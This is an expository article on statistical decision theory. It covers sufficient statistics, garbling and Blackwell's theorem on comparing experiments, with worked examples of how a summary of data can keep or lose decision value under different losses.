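# Blackwell sufficiency and what a representation must keep to lose no decision value

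## What a representation is and what it means to lose decision value

A representation is a summary of data that someone keeps in place of the data and uses to make decisions. A doctor's note that a blood test was "high" is a representation of the laboratory's reading, and the list of numbers that an inner layer of a neural network computes from a photograph is a representation of the photograph. Most summaries leave out some information, and whether that information matters depends on the decision. A doctor may need only the word "high" to order a second test, but may need the reading itself to set a dose.

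Statistical decision theory measures the decision value lost by a summary by comparing the loss a decision-maker can expect when choosing with the summary alone to the loss expected with the full data. In 1922, R. A. Fisher introduced the sufficient statistic, a summary that keeps all the information the data contain about an unknown quantity. Around 1950, the statistician David Blackwell and others connected sufficiency to decisions. Blackwell's theorem states that a summary serves every decision problem as well as the raw data exactly when it is sufficient. For one fixed problem, a much coarser summary is often enough.

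### States, observations and posteriors

The *state* $Y$ is the unknown fact on which the outcome of an action depends, such as whether a patient has a disease or, in a prediction task, the correct label. The *observation* $X$ is what the decision-maker sees. An *experiment* is a family of probability distributions over observations, one for each possible state, written $P(x \mid y)$. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) defines the word this way, so a camera or a questionnaire is also an experiment. Economists tend to call an experiment a "signal", and engineers tend to call it a "channel".

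Before observing anything, the decision-maker holds a *prior* $\pi(y)$, a probability for each state. Afterwards Bayes' rule turns it into a *posterior*, the probability of each state given the observation:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi(y)\,P(x \mid y)}{\sum_{y'} \pi(y')\,P(x \mid y')}.$$

Suppose the state $Y$ is 0 or 1 and the observation takes four equally likely values. The posterior probability that $Y=1$ is 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 for these values, respectively.

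| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | $x_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $P(Y=1 \mid x)$ | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| $P(x \mid Y=0)$ | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| $P(x \mid Y=1)$ | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

The prior probability of $Y=1$ is the average of the four posteriors, 0.5. Posteriors always average to the prior when each is weighted by the probability of its observation. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, an online lecture for economists, calls this property mean preservation. The two lower rows of the table are the experiment itself, calculated by running Bayes' rule backwards. For instance, $P(x_4 \mid Y=1)$ is $0.25 \times 0.9 / 0.5 = 0.45$.

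### Representations and garblings

A *representation* (statisticians say *statistic*) is a function of the observation, $T = f(X)$, possibly with some noise added. In the example, let $T$ record only whether the posterior exceeds one half, so $T=0$ covers $x_1$ and $x_2$, and $T=1$ covers $x_3$ and $x_4$. Someone who sees only $T=1$ can't tell whether the posterior was 0.6 or 0.9, so their posterior probability that $Y=1$ is the average, 0.75. After $T=0$, it is 0.25.

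$T$ is also an experiment in its own right, with $P(T=1 \mid Y=1) = 0.30 + 0.45 = 0.75$ and $P(T=1 \mid Y=0) = 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25$. It stands to $X$ in a relation called *garbling*. One signal is a garbling of another when a random rule $K$ that does not depend on the state can produce the first from the second:

$$P(t \mid y) = \sum_x K(t \mid x)\,P(x \mid y) \quad \text{for every state } y.$$

The rule $K$ does not depend on $y$. *On Experiments* (van Rooyen, 2025) describes the rule as noise that corrupts the original experiment, although the rule may simply discard part of the result. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang, 2022) gives the example of an instrument that is right three times in four. Reading it once is a garbling of reading it twice, because one can take two readings and discard the second.

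Garbling is a relation between distributions, so it does not require one signal to have been derived from the other. Liang gives the example of two noisy measurements of the same quantity, one with noise of variance 1 and the other with noise of variance 2. The noisier measurement is a garbling of the better one even if two unconnected instruments produced them. In that case, someone with both readings does better than someone with only the better one. A representation computed from $X$ is simpler because all of its information about the state comes through $X$.

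### Loss, Bayes risk and decision value

A *decision problem* consists of a set of actions and a *loss* $L(y,a)$ for taking action $a$ when the state is $y$, together with a prior where one is used. Economists usually write payoffs, which are losses with the sign reversed. Blackwell identified each action with its list of losses, one for each state. This is useful because it leaves out everything about the action that cannot affect the choice.

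Suppose the decision-maker's current belief gives state $y$ the probability $q(y)$. The sensible action is the one with the lowest expected loss, which Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, states for classifiers as the rule of predicting whichever class has the lowest expected cost. Write the loss of that best action as

$$r(q) = \min_a \sum_y q(y)\,L(y,a).$$

The *Bayes risk* with $X$ is the average of this quantity over the posteriors that $X$ produces, and it is the lowest expected loss that anyone can attain with $X$ under the given prior:

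$$R_X = \sum_x P(x)\; r\big(P(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The *decision value* of $X$ is the amount by which observing $X$ lowers the Bayes risk from its value under the prior alone, $V_X = r(\pi) - R_X$. For the representation $T$, the corresponding quantities are $R_T$ and $V_T$. *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026) traces this way of valuing information back at least to Blackwell and notes that Morris DeGroot later extended it to arbitrary losses. A representation loses decision value when $R_T$ is higher than $R_X$. As de Heide (2026) points out in *Statistical reduction before the target is known*, $R_T$ can never be lower than $R_X$, because anyone who has $X$ can compute $T$ from it and make the same decision as someone who has only $T$.

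In the four-outcome example with *zero-one loss*, the task is to guess $Y$, and the loss is 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a correct one. With $X$, the best guess is 0 after $x_1$ or $x_2$ and 1 after $x_3$ or $x_4$. The error probabilities are 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, which average 0.25. With $T$, the best guess is the value $T$ indicates, and it is wrong with probability 0.25 each time. The two Bayes risks are therefore equal, even though $T$ merges the four outcomes into two.

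For the other loss, suppose that the choice is whether to act, where acting when $Y=0$ costs 4, failing to act when $Y=1$ costs 1, and the right choice costs nothing. An unpleasant operation for a mild complaint has roughly this shape. If $p$ is the probability that $Y=1$, acting has expected loss $4(1-p)$ and not acting has expected loss $p$, so acting is better only when $p > 4/5$. *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* (2026) derives the general threshold for treating a patient, which is the cost of a false positive divided by the sum of the two error costs. With $X$ one acts only after $x_4$, and the expected loss is

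$$R_X = \tfrac14\,(0.1 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 4 \times 0.1) = 0.375.$$

With $T$ the posterior is 0.25 or 0.75. Neither exceeds 0.8, so one never acts, and $R_T = \tfrac12(0.25 + 0.75) = 0.5$.

| Bayes risk | Prior only | With $T$ | With $X$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-one loss | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4-to-1 loss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 |

Under zero-one loss, $T$ keeps the whole decision value of 0.25. Under the 4-to-1 loss, it keeps none of the 0.125 that $X$ provides, because a person who sees $T$ makes the same decision as a person who sees nothing.

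The shape of $r$ explains this. For a fixed loss, $r$ is a minimum of straight lines in $p$, so it is concave and has a kink wherever the best action changes. Merging two observations replaces their posteriors with an average. If both posteriors lie on the same straight piece of $r$, merging them does not increase the expected loss. Under zero-one loss, $r(p) = \min(p, 1-p)$ has its kink at 0.5, and $T$ merges only posteriors on the same side of it. Under the 4-to-1 loss, the kink moves to 0.8, between the posteriors 0.6 and 0.9 that $T$ merges. The merged posterior of 0.75 has an expected loss of 0.75, while keeping the two observations separate gives an average expected loss of 0.5. Merging therefore adds 0.25 to the expected loss in the half of cases where one of these observations occurs, which accounts for the missing 0.125.

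The number of bits that $T$ preserves is a poor guide to its decision value. Mutual information, Claude Shannon's measure of how much one variable reduces uncertainty about another, is about 0.28 bits between $X$ and $Y$ and about 0.19 between $T$ and $Y$. Under zero-one loss, having the missing 0.09 bits would not improve decisions, and under the other loss even the 0.19 bits that $T$ keeps do not improve them. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* (2017) makes the same distinction between the amount of information that a signal preserves and the part relevant to a given decision problem.

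The prior matters as much as the loss. De Heide observes that a change of prior can always be replaced by a change of loss, because the Bayes risk under a new prior $\rho$ equals the Bayes risk under the old prior $\pi$ with $L(y,a)$ replaced by $\rho(y)L(y,a)/\pi(y)$. If the experiment in the example stays the same but $Y=1$ has prior probability 0.2, plain zero-one loss behaves like the 4-to-1 loss multiplied by 0.4, and the error rates are 0.15 with $X$ and 0.2 with $T$. The first calculation therefore shows only that $T$ is good enough for guessing $Y$ when the two states are equally likely beforehand.

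### Dropping an irrelevant coin toss

Some information can be discarded without raising the Bayes risk, whatever the loss function or prior. Suppose the observation is a pair $(X, C)$, where $C$ is a fair coin toss independent of $(X, Y)$. Then $P(x,c \mid y) = \tfrac12 P(x \mid y)$. The factor of one half appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator of Bayes' rule, so it cancels for every prior, and the posterior after $(x,c)$ equals the posterior after $x$. Since the Bayes risk depends on the observation only through the posteriors, dropping $C$ leaves it unchanged in every decision problem.

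A person who has discarded the coin toss and later finds a decision rule that needs it can toss another coin. The pair of $X$ and the new toss has the same distribution as the original pair, whichever state holds. More generally, in de Heide's finite setting, a statistic preserves the Bayes risk of every problem if and only if some random rule, the same for all states, can use it to regenerate the distribution of the full data.

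$T$ fails that test. To regenerate $X$ after $T=1$, one would have to produce $x_4$ with probability $0.45/0.75 = 0.6$ if $Y=1$ and $0.05/0.25 = 0.2$ if $Y=0$. Choosing between these probabilities requires knowing $Y$, which is unknown.

### Three questions about a representation

A representation is *decision-sufficient* when it allows an optimal action under one fixed loss and one fixed distribution. With equally likely states, $T$ is decision-sufficient for zero-one loss but not for the 4-to-1 loss. Sevetlidis (2026), in *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning*, gives the example of two inputs for which the probability of the label 1 is 0.55 and 0.95. A classifier that only has to name the more likely label can treat them as the same input, but a forecaster scored on the accuracy of the probability it reports must distinguish them.

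A representation that fails for even one problem is not enough for every problem, and $T$ fails under the 4-to-1 loss. In the four-outcome example, merging any two outcomes fails under some loss. We can put the decision threshold between any two different posteriors by choosing the ratio of the losses for the two errors, and a person who cannot tell the observations apart will then take the wrong action on one of them. To show that a representation is enough for every problem, we can check a single condition on the distributions instead of infinitely many losses. Blackwell (1953) proved this equivalence in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* without restricting it to finitely many outcomes.

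Systems can hold the same information in different forms. Suppose three machines have just observed $x_4$. One stores the number 0.9, another stores the label "4", and the third stores that label after a fixed scrambling of the four labels. Each can recover the same information, so every Bayes risk is the same for all three. But only the first stores the probability in a form that a later step could compare directly with a threshold of 0.8. In this sense, an *explicit representation* of a quantity is an encoding that the system's own later computation reads and uses, rather than one from which an outsider could work out the quantity.

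The probabilities and losses determine whether a representation holds enough information, for one decision problem or for all of them. Good decisions don't reveal the form in which a system holds that information. Sevetlidis notes that one can add unused coordinates to a representation, or transform them, without changing any predictions. Researchers who study networks often train a probe, a small model that tries to read a variable from a network's internal values. On Sevetlidis's account, a successful probe shows that the variable is accessible to that kind of probe, while a failed one may reflect a weak probe or too little data as easily as missing information. Even a successful probe doesn't show whether the network uses the variable. In the four-outcome example, a lookup table with the single instruction to act on $x_4$ makes every 4-to-1 decision optimally without containing any probabilities.

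## Sufficient statistics from Fisher to Halmos and Savage, 1922–1949

The idea of sufficiency arose from the need to summarize large data sets, before anyone tied it to decisions. In *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics*, Fisher (1922) described the purpose of statistical methods as "the reduction of data", which meant replacing a set of numbers too large for anyone to take in with a few numbers that keep as much of the relevant information as possible. By relevant information he meant whatever helps to estimate the *parameters*, the unknown constants of the distribution that produced the data. The parameter here plays the role of the state. Stigler, in *Fisher in 1921*, calls Fisher's article arguably the most influential on mathematical statistics in the twentieth century.

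The idea of sufficiency grew out of a practical comparison between two ways of estimating the spread of normally distributed errors. One is to average their absolute deviations from the mean and rescale the result. The other is to take the square root of their average squared deviation. Both methods give the right answer in an infinite sample, but Fisher calculated that the first requires about 14 per cent more observations to be equally accurate. He also found that once the average squared deviation is known, the average absolute deviation adds no information about the spread. According to *Sufficient Statistics*, an online notebook, Fisher apparently first noted this property in 1920, without naming it.

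In 1922 he made it a general criterion. A statistic is *sufficient* when "no other statistic which can be calculated from the same sample" adds information about the parameter. Mathematically, once the value of the sufficient statistic is fixed, the distribution of any other statistic no longer involves the parameter. Since the other statistic may be the complete data, this leads to the modern definition of *classical sufficiency*:

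$$P(x \mid T=t,\, y) = P(x \mid T=t) \quad \text{for every state } y \text{ in which } T=t \text{ is possible.}$$

Whatever $T$ leaves out is then noise, which a person could regenerate without knowing the state.

### Four tosses of a coin

Suppose a coin lands heads with unknown probability $\theta$, and let $T$ be the number of heads in $n$ independent tosses. Any particular sequence with $t$ heads has probability $\theta^t(1-\theta)^{n-t}$, whatever the order. There are $\binom{n}{t}$ such sequences, so

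$$P(x \mid T=t,\,\theta) = \frac{\theta^t(1-\theta)^{n-t}}{\binom{n}{t}\,\theta^t(1-\theta)^{n-t}} = \frac{1}{\binom{n}{t}}.$$

The bias cancels. For two heads in four tosses, the numbers are as follows.

| | $\theta = 0.5$ | $\theta = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of heads, heads, tails, tails | 0.0625 | 0.0256 |
| Probability of two heads in any order | 0.375 | 0.1536 |
| Probability of that order, given two heads | 1/6 | 1/6 |

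MIT OpenCourseWare's *Sufficiency* describes the data as generated in two steps, first drawing the number of heads and then choosing an order at random. Only the first step involves $\theta$. Someone who knows only that there were two heads can mark two cards "heads" and two "tails", shuffle them, and deal out a sequence with the same distribution as the original.

Recording only the first toss would not be enough. If it was heads, the probability that the other three are also heads is $\theta^3$, which is 0.125 for the fair coin and 0.512 for the biased one, so nobody can regenerate those three tosses with the right probabilities without knowing $\theta$.

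### The factorization criterion

Fisher admitted that his criterion was little help in finding a sufficient statistic, because using it required already having a candidate and knowing its joint distribution with every other statistic. He proposed the method of *maximum likelihood*, which picks the parameter value that makes the observed data most probable. He believed this would always yield a sufficient statistic, though he said he was not satisfied with the rigour of any proof he could offer.

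That belief was too strong. In the four-outcome example of the previous section, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are more probable when $Y=0$, and $x_3$ and $x_4$ are more probable when $Y=1$. The maximum-likelihood estimate of $Y$ is therefore the two-valued $T$ of that example, which is not sufficient. Fisher had continuously varying parameters in mind, but *Sufficient Statistics* also notes that maximum-likelihood estimates are not always sufficient.

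A simpler test is to look at the formula for the probability of the data. The *factorization criterion* states that $T$ is sufficient exactly when one can write

$$P(x \mid y) = g\big(T(x),\, y\big)\,h(x),$$

where $g$ involves the data only through $T$, and $h$ does not involve the state. Fisher had already used a factorization of this kind in 1922, and described it as merely a mathematical expression of sufficiency. *Sufficiency and Estimation* (2003), a set of lecture notes from MIT, credits Jerzy Neyman with a first form of the theorem in 1935 and Paul Halmos and L. J. Savage with a much more general one in 1949.

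For a finite sample space the proof is short. Suppose the factorization holds, and let $H(t)$ be the sum of $h(x)$ over all observations with $T(x)=t$. Then $P(T=t \mid y) = g(t,y)H(t)$, and for any $x$ with $T(x)=t$,

$$P(x \mid T=t,\, y) = \frac{g(t,y)\,h(x)}{g(t,y)\,H(t)} = \frac{h(x)}{H(t)},$$

which does not depend on $y$. Conversely, suppose $T$ is sufficient. Set $g(t,y) = P(T=t \mid y)$ and $h(x) = P(x \mid T=T(x))$, which is the same for every state in which that value of $T$ is possible. Their product is $P(x \mid y)$ by the definition of conditional probability. In a state where the value of $T$ is impossible, both sides are zero.

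For the coin, $g(t,\theta) = \theta^t(1-\theta)^{n-t}$ and $h(x)=1$. The criterion also finds sufficient statistics that are harder to guess. *Sufficiency and Estimation* gives the example of positive observations with density $x^{\theta-1}e^{-x}/\Gamma(\theta)$, where $\Gamma(\theta)$ is a constant that makes the total probability 1. The joint density of $n$ independent observations is

$$\frac{(x_1x_2\cdots x_n)^{\theta-1}\,e^{-(x_1+\cdots+x_n)}}{\Gamma(\theta)^n}.$$

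The factor that involves the state $\theta$ depends on the data only through the product $x_1x_2\cdots x_n$, so the product is sufficient. The sum appears only in $h$, so it adds no information about $\theta$ beyond what the product provides.

With continuous data, each exact observation usually has probability zero, so the criterion needs densities instead of probabilities. Halmos and Savage proved the criterion for *dominated* families of distributions. A measure assigns a size to each set of observations, as length does for intervals. A family is dominated by a measure $\mu$ when every set of size zero under $\mu$ has probability zero under every distribution in the family. The whole space must also be covered by countably many sets of finite size under $\mu$. Every distribution then has a density relative to $\mu$, and the criterion applies to those densities.

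Counting points works as the measure for any finite sample space, and length works for the normal distributions. A family is not dominated if it contains, for each number between 0 and 1, the distribution that produces that number with certainty. The measure would have to give each of uncountably many points a positive size, which the technical condition rules out.

### The minimal sufficient statistic

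The complete data are always sufficient, since keeping all of them loses no information. A sufficient statistic is *minimal* when one can compute it from every other sufficient statistic. A minimal sufficient statistic therefore reduces the data as far as possible without losing information about the state.

With finitely many states, the minimal statistic has a simple form. Choose any prior $\pi$ that gives every state a positive probability, and let $p(x)$ be the list of posterior probabilities $P(y \mid x)$, one for each state. Rearranging Bayes' rule gives

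$$P(x \mid y) = \frac{P(y \mid x)}{\pi(y)} \; P(x), \qquad P(x) = \sum_{y'} \pi(y')\,P(x \mid y').$$

This is already a factorization. The fraction depends on the data only through $p(x)$, and $P(x)$ is an average over the states, so it does not depend on which one is true. The posterior is therefore sufficient. To show that it is minimal, take any other sufficient statistic $S$ and substitute $g(S(x),y)h(x)$ for $P(x \mid y)$ in Bayes' rule. The factor $h(x)$ cancels:

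$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi(y)\,g(S(x),y)}{\sum_{y'}\pi(y')\,g(S(x),y')}.$$

Anyone who has $S$ can compute this.

The *likelihood ratios* $P(x \mid y)/P(x \mid y_0)$, which compare each state with a fixed reference state $y_0$, hold the same information. Multiplying them by the prior odds gives the posterior odds, and dividing the posterior odds by the prior odds recovers them. If some observations are impossible in the reference state, one can divide by the average $P(x)$ instead. The four-outcome example has only one ratio.

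| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | $x_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $P(x \mid Y=1)/P(x \mid Y=0)$ | 1/9 | 2/3 | 3/2 | 9 |
| Posterior of $Y=1$, prior 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Posterior of $Y=1$, prior 0.2 | 0.027 | 0.143 | 0.273 | 0.692 |

Changing the prior changes the posteriors, but the four observations still have four different posteriors, so a sufficient statistic cannot merge any of them. Suppose the coin's probability of heads is either 0.5 or 0.8. After four tosses with $t$ heads, the likelihood ratio of 0.8 to 0.5 is $0.0256 \times 4^t$. This ratio is different for each number of heads and does not depend on their order, so the number of heads is a minimal sufficient statistic.

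### Kolmogorov's definition

Fisher would not have welcomed a prior in this argument, because he considered it arbitrary to assign probabilities to a parameter about whose frequencies nothing was known. His example was again a probability $p$ of success. An angle $\phi$ with $\sin\phi = 2p-1$ describes it equally well, yet a uniform prior on $\phi$ is not uniform on $p$. After three heads in four tosses, the posterior mean of $p$ is 0.667 under a uniform prior on $p$ and 0.70 under a uniform prior on $\phi$.

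Both answers, however, depend only on there being three heads, not on where the tail fell. Andrei Kolmogorov made this the definition of sufficiency in a paper on the normal distribution, *Sur l'estimation statistique des paramètres de la loi de Gauss* (Kolmogoroff, 1942). On his definition, $T$ is sufficient if, for every prior, the posterior given the data depends on the data only through $T$. This is called *Bayesian sufficiency*, and because the condition covers every prior, no one has to choose one.

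With finitely many states and observations, Kolmogorov's definition agrees with Fisher's. If $T$ is sufficient in Fisher's sense, the factor $h(x)$ cancels from Bayes' rule for every prior, so the posterior depends on the data only through $T$. Conversely, if the posterior is a function of $T$ under even one prior that gives every state positive probability, the rearranged Bayes' rule above is a factorization through $T$, so $T$ is sufficient in Fisher's sense. With infinitely many states, the two definitions can differ in special cases.

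### When only part of the state matters

Often only part of the state is of interest. Fisher noted that someone may want a population's standard deviation but not its mean, and that this changes which information is relevant. Kolmogorov's definition seems easy to adapt to this case by defining $T$ as sufficient for the part of interest if the posterior of that part depends only on $T$ and the prior for the whole state.

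In the 1960s the Czech statistician Jaroslav Hájek called this version of the definition "void". He proved in *On Basic Concepts of Statistics* that any statistic that satisfies it is already sufficient for the whole state, unless the part of interest is a constant.

For example, one coin lands heads with probability 0.8 if $Y=1$ and 0.2 if $Y=0$, and a second coin does the same for another unknown, $Z$. The first coin alone fails the test even if only $Y$ is of interest, because the definition covers every prior, including one under which $Y$ and $Z$ are certain to be equal and each value has probability one half. Under that prior, heads on the first coin gives $Y=1$ a posterior probability of 0.8. If the second coin also lands heads, the probability rises to $0.64/0.68 \approx 0.94$, and if it lands tails, it falls to 0.5.

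Hájek's proof generalises this. If $T$ is not sufficient for the whole state, it has the same value at two observations, $x_1$ and $x_2$, for which the likelihood ratio of some pair of states, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, differs. If the part of interest also differs between $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, a prior that gives each state probability one half produces different posteriors for that part after $x_1$ and $x_2$. If the part of interest is the same in both states, take a state $\theta_3$ where it has another value. Either the likelihood ratio of $\theta_1$ to $\theta_3$ or that of $\theta_2$ to $\theta_3$ must differ between $x_1$ and $x_2$, because otherwise the ratio of $\theta_1$ to $\theta_2$ would be the same at both observations. A prior on $\theta_3$ and the state whose ratio to it differs therefore produces different posteriors for the part of interest.

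The objection is to letting the prior link the two parts of the state arbitrarily. If one allows only priors under which $Y$ and $Z$ are independent, the first coin is enough for $Y$. Hájek instead left the priors unrestricted and placed two conditions on $T$. Its distribution must depend only on the part of interest. For each value of that part, one must also be able to pick a distribution of the data, or a mixture of several, so that $T$ is classically sufficient for the family picked. The first coin meets both conditions, since one can fix $Z=0$ throughout.

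Hájek then showed that, for losses that are convex in the decision and depend only on the part of interest, a rule based on $T$ can do at least as well as any rule based on the full data, as measured by the worst expected loss over the unwanted part of the state. The mean and variance of a normal sample are together sufficient for both unknown parameters, but they did not meet his original definition for the population mean alone, because their distribution also depends on the population variance. Before publication, he therefore broadened the definition to include any statistic that met the original one for some more detailed part of the state.

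### Dependence on the model and the step to decisions

A statistic is sufficient only relative to a model, the family of distributions considered possible. Fisher treated the choice of that family as a separate problem for the practical statistician, who could afterwards test how well it fit the data. *Sufficiency and Estimation* notes that if one assumes only that the observations are independent draws from the same unknown distribution, the sorted list of observations is sufficient, so one may discard their order. If one also assumes a normal distribution with known variance, the sample mean alone is sufficient.

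Wrongly assuming that observations follow a normal curve can lead to a poor choice of estimate. Fisher considered lines drawn at random angles through a point one unit from a straight line. The positions where they cross the line follow a symmetrical curve that looks a little like the normal one. But the mean of 100 positions has the same distribution as a single position, so it is no better as an estimate of the centre.

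The coin's sufficient statistic also depends on the model. Suppose the first toss is fair and each later toss matches the previous one with unknown probability $r$. Two heads followed by two tails then has probability $r^2(1-r)/2$, while strict alternation starting with heads has probability $(1-r)^3/2$. The two are equally likely when $r=0.5$, but the first is 16 times as likely when $r=0.8$. Both sequences contain two heads, so the number of heads is no longer sufficient. A narrower model can allow a greater reduction. If the coin is either fair or two-headed, we need to record only whether every toss was heads. The encyclopaedia article *Sufficiency* warns that applied statisticians sometimes questionably invoke sufficiency to justify reporting only means and standard deviations.

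At the end of their 1949 paper, Halmos and Savage also sketched an argument for using sufficient statistics in decisions. As with the discarded coin toss in the previous section, a person who has only a sufficient $T$ can draw artificial data from $P(x \mid T=t)$. Any decision rule applied to these data has the same expected loss in every state as it would have on the original data. This proves that a sufficient statistic loses no decision value. It leaves open whether a statistic that loses no value in any decision problem must be sufficient, and how to compare two experiments when neither is a function of the other. Blackwell's theorem, which dates from 1949 to 1953, settled both questions.

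## Blackwell's theorem, 1949–1953

Classical sufficiency compares a statistic with the data it is computed from, but many pairs of signals are not related in this way. Suppose the state $Y$ is 0 or 1 with equal prior probabilities. Signal $A$ equals $Y$ with probability 0.75 and $1 - Y$ otherwise. Signal $B$ equals $Y$ with probability 0.15 and is blank otherwise. Neither signal is a function of the other, so a decision-maker who can have only one needs another way to compare them.

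### Comparing attainable losses

Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman proposed a way to compare experiments in 1949, which Blackwell cited in 1951 as a private communication. In a given decision problem, each rule for choosing actions from an experiment's signal, including randomized rules, produces a list of expected losses, one for each state. One experiment is *more informative* than another if, in every decision problem, its set of attainable lists contains the other's. The definition does not involve a prior.

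When the problem is to guess $Y$ under zero-one loss, the expected loss in a state is the probability of a wrong guess there.

| Rule | Error when $Y=0$ | Error when $Y=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Guess the state that $A$ names | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Guess 0 unless $B$ reveals a 1 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Guess 1 unless $B$ reveals a 0 | 0.85 | 0 |

Neither signal is more informative than the other. Someone with $B$ can't match the first row, because $B$ is blank with probability 0.85 in either state and any guess made on a blank is wrong in one of them, so the two error probabilities add up to at least 0.85. Someone with $A$ can't match the second row, because both readings of $A$ occur when $Y=0$. The only way never to be wrong in that state is to guess 0 every time, which is always wrong when $Y=1$.

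In his 1951 paper, Blackwell showed that some weaker-looking comparisons are equivalent to this one. We can compare either the lowest attainable sum of losses over the states or the lowest attainable worst-case loss, provided we do so for every decision problem. The sum is enough because reweighting the losses between states just gives another decision problem, which the comparison already covers. A person who assigns prior probabilities and a person who guards against the worst state therefore agree on which experiments are better for every problem.

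Blackwell compared experiments by asking whether one could imitate the other. He called an experiment *sufficient* for a second one if the second is a garbling of it. This extends classical sufficiency, which relates a statistic to its own data, to any two experiments on the same states. He proved that a sufficient experiment is always more informative, but he could prove the converse only for two states and wrote that the general case was unsolved. He also reported Sherman's observation that part of the two-state result had appeared, "somewhat disguised", in *Inequalities*, a 1934 book by Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya.

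Sherman and Charles Stein then proved the converse for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell removed that restriction in 1953 with a new proof. Some writers therefore call it the Blackwell–Sherman–Stein theorem. *Comparison of Quantum Statistical Models* (Buscemi, 2010) uses that name and extends the theorem to quantum systems.

### The equivalent conditions

Let $P$ and $Q$ be two experiments on the same finite set of states, with finitely many outcomes $x$ and $z$ respectively. By the theorem, the following conditions are equivalent.

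1. $Q$ is a garbling of $P$. There is a random rule $K$, the same for all states, with $Q(z \mid y) = \sum_x K(z \mid x)P(x \mid y)$.
2. In every decision problem, $P$ makes attainable every list of expected losses that $Q$ makes attainable.
3. In every decision problem, the Bayes risk with $P$ is no higher than with $Q$.
4. The posteriors after $P$ are at least as spread out as those after $Q$. That is, under a prior that gives every state positive probability, every convex function of the posterior has at least as high an expected value with $P$ as with $Q$.

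A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. When these conditions hold, $P$ *dominates* $Q$, or ranks above it in the *Blackwell order*. If two experiments are garblings of each other, each dominates the other, and they are equally good for every problem.

### A garbling can be simulated

Suppose $Q$ is a garbling of $P$, and someone has a decision rule $d$ that assigns an action to each outcome of $Q$. A person who observes only $P$ can use the same rule. After seeing $x$, they draw an artificial outcome $z$ with the probabilities $K(z \mid x)$ and take the action $d(z)$. Their expected loss in state $y$ is

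$$\sum_x P(x \mid y)\sum_z K(z \mid x)\,L(y,d(z)) = \sum_z Q(z \mid y)\,L(y,d(z)),$$

which is exactly the expected loss of someone who observes $Q$. The same holds if $d$ itself randomizes. This proves condition 2. Averaging the losses over any prior then gives condition 3.

Halmos and Savage had used this device for sufficient statistics, and it works only because $K$ does not depend on the state. A decision-maker who only wants to minimize expected loss under a prior can skip the random draw, since some action the draw might select does at least as well as the average.

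### If no garbling exists, some decision problem shows it

For the converse, suppose $Q$ is not a garbling of $P$. We need to find a decision problem in which $P$ does worse than $Q$.

Write $Q$ as a table of probabilities with a row for each state and a column for each outcome $z$. Every garbling of $P$ that has these same outcomes is a table of the same size. The set of all such tables is convex, because a mixture of two random rules is another random rule, and it is also closed and bounded. The table for $Q$ lies outside this set. By the separating hyperplane theorem, a flat boundary can then be placed between the two. In other words, there are numbers $L(y,z)$ such that

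$$\sum_{y,z} L(y,z)\,Q(z \mid y) \;<\; \sum_{y,z} L(y,z)\,G(z \mid y) \quad \text{for every garbling } G \text{ of } P.$$

We can interpret $L(y,z)$ as the loss from taking action $z$ in state $y$, and give the $n$ states equal prior probabilities. Someone who observes $Q$ can take the action that matches the outcome, and their expected loss is then the left-hand side divided by $n$. Any rule that someone who observes $P$ uses to choose among these actions assigns probabilities to the actions $z$ after each $x$. The rule is therefore a garbling of $P$, and its expected loss is the right-hand side divided by $n$ for some $G$. The observer of $Q$ does strictly better, which contradicts condition 3. The same contradiction follows under any other prior that gives every state positive probability, because rescaling the losses can offset the change of prior.

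The 4-to-1 loss from the first section provides such a boundary between $B$ and the garblings of $A$. Acting when $Y=0$ costs 4, and failing to act when $Y=1$ costs 1. Someone with $B$ acts only when it reveals a 1. They lose nothing when $Y=0$ and 0.85 on average when $Y=1$, so their losses add up to 0.85. Someone with $A$ acts with some probability $k_1$ when it names 1 and with some probability $k_0$ when it names 0. Their losses add up to

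$$4(0.25k_1 + 0.75k_0) + 1 - (0.75k_1 + 0.25k_0) = 1 + 0.25k_1 + 2.75k_0.$$

This sum is at least 1 for any values of the two probabilities, so no garbling of $A$ can reproduce $B$. Halving the sums gives Bayes risks of 0.5 with $A$ and 0.425 with $B$. No garbling of $B$ can reproduce $A$ either, because under zero-one loss the error probabilities add up to 0.5 with $A$ and to at least 0.85 with $B$. The Bayes risks are then 0.25 with $A$ and 0.425 with $B$.

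This half of the theorem is difficult because condition 3 seems too weak. For each loss, it guarantees a rule that lets the observer of $P$ do as well as the observer of $Q$, but the rule might be different for each loss, while a garbling is one rule that works for all of them. Börgers (2023), in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance*, obtains a single rule from condition 3 by using a zero-sum game instead of a hyperplane. One player chooses losses to make $P$ look as bad as possible relative to $Q$, and the other chooses a random rule to prevent this. The game has an equilibrium, and under condition 3 the second player's equilibrium rule does at least as well as $Q$ for every choice of losses. If the rule produced some outcome more often than $Q$ does in some state, the first player could make it do worse than $Q$ by assigning a loss only to that outcome in that state. The rule must therefore reproduce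 $Q$ exactly.

The hyperplane proof needs only one prior and one list of actions, with as many actions as $Q$ has outcomes. *A Proof of Blackwell's Theorem* (2017) proves such a version, fixing the action set and the prior and varying only the decision-maker's utility.

### The spread of the posteriors

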